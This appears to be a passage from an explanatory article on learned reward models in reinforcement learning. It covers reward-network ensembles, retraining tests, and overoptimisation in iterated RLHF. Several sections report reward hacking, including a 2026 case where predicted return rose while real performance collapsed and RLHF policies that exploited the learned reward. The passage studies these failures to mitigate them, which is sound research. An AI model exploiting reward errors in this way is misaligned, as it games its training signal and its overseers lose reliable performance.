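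The researchers also plotted the distribution of the highest recovered reward on any square. Ensembles tended to have lower maximums than single networks, which supports the researchers' explanation.

A calculation that is not part of the study illustrates why averaging has such a large effect on peaks. Suppose 200 unseen squares have independent, normally distributed errors, and the best inside square scores 2.7 standard deviations above their average. With a single network, the chance that at least one unseen square scores higher is about 50%. Averaging five independent networks reduces the standard deviation of the errors to 45% of its original value, and the chance falls below one in a million. If half of the error variance is common to all five networks, the chance is about 5%.

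### Does averaging count as smoothing?

Averaging tends to make a plot less jagged, but it isn't smoothing in the sense of a penalty on jumps, because it doesn't compare neighbouring steps. It shrinks jumps caused by independent errors but keeps a jump that all five networks have learned, such as one at the doorway between the rooms, whereas a penalty on jumps shrinks both.

LEOPARD's penalty applies to steps in stored episodes, so it would have little direct effect in a room that the sampler rarely enters. Averaging, by contrast, has the most effect where the networks disagree most, usually where they have little data. But it can't remove an error that every network learns from the same labels, such as the bonus for joint speed in Reacher.

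McKinney and colleagues tested ensembles only in the grid. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested them in half-cheetah, with frozen rewards learned from simulated feedback on single steps. For comparisons, and for descriptions that assign a reward to a group of similar steps, averaging several networks raised the new agents' returns to the level of agents trained on the true reward and made the four runs more consistent. For ratings, demonstrations and corrections, averaging lowered the returns, a difference the researchers don't explain.

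### Later retraining tests

A narrow range of segments does not seem to be the only cause of retraining failures. In their main experiments, Metz and colleagues drew 10,000 segments per task from 20 stages of training, so the data ranged from clumsy to expert behaviour. With error-free feedback, some fresh agents matched the experts in three tasks, but in Swimmer and Ant fresh agents did much worse than agents trained on the true reward.

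The recovered reward's correlation with the true reward was a poor predictor of how well the retrained agents performed. In Ant, the correlation was strong but the agents did poorly, while in Humanoid it was lower and some agents came close to expert level. Metz and colleagues measured the correlation on recorded behaviour, so it would miss any falsely high rewards for other behaviour. Moderate label noise sometimes raised returns while making the reward less accurate, and they suggest that the noise acted like label smoothing.

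Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran the test on rewards that start from a hand-written function. Their method learns a correction from sampled preferences and adds it to the original reward. A penalty pulls the correction towards zero on trajectories that the original function already ranks correctly. New policies trained with different seeds came close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose monitoring. The hand-written part may help by giving sensible values where there are no labels.

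With much longer training, the true return fell in glucose monitoring but rose in the pandemic task. The researchers recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps that the method used to repair the reward. This limits how far the new policy can exploit the remaining errors in the reward but doesn't correct them.

A single retraining run can also miss rare failures. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* describes a frozen-reward experiment (2026) in which, for one seed, the predicted return rose far above any achievable true return while real performance collapsed. That reward wasn't learned from comparisons, and the policy continued from earlier training, so the case is only loosely comparable.

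With language models, how well a reward model works also depends on the policy it is used to train. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reinforcement learning worked about equally well with reward models whose benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Results dropped significantly when the policy and the reward model came from different base models, or when the training prompts differed from those used to train the reward model.

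In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a language model over four rounds. In each round, a gold reward model labelled responses to 1,000 instructions, and a smaller model learned the reward from those labels. Restarting the language model from its original version each round was more reliable than continuing from the previous round's version, which often couldn't recover once it had exploited the reward.

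The comparison of data sets also bears on the half-cheetah explanation. Training the reward model on a mixture of labels from all rounds worked only slightly better than training it on the same number from the latest round, and keeping every label worked better than either. In this setting, the number of labels seems to have mattered more than their spread across rounds.

Wolf and colleagues found no significant gain from averaging the reward models from successive rounds over using the latest one, although averaging did better with larger reward models. Their models were trained on different rounds of data, whereas the five networks in the two-room grid learned from random samples of the same labels.
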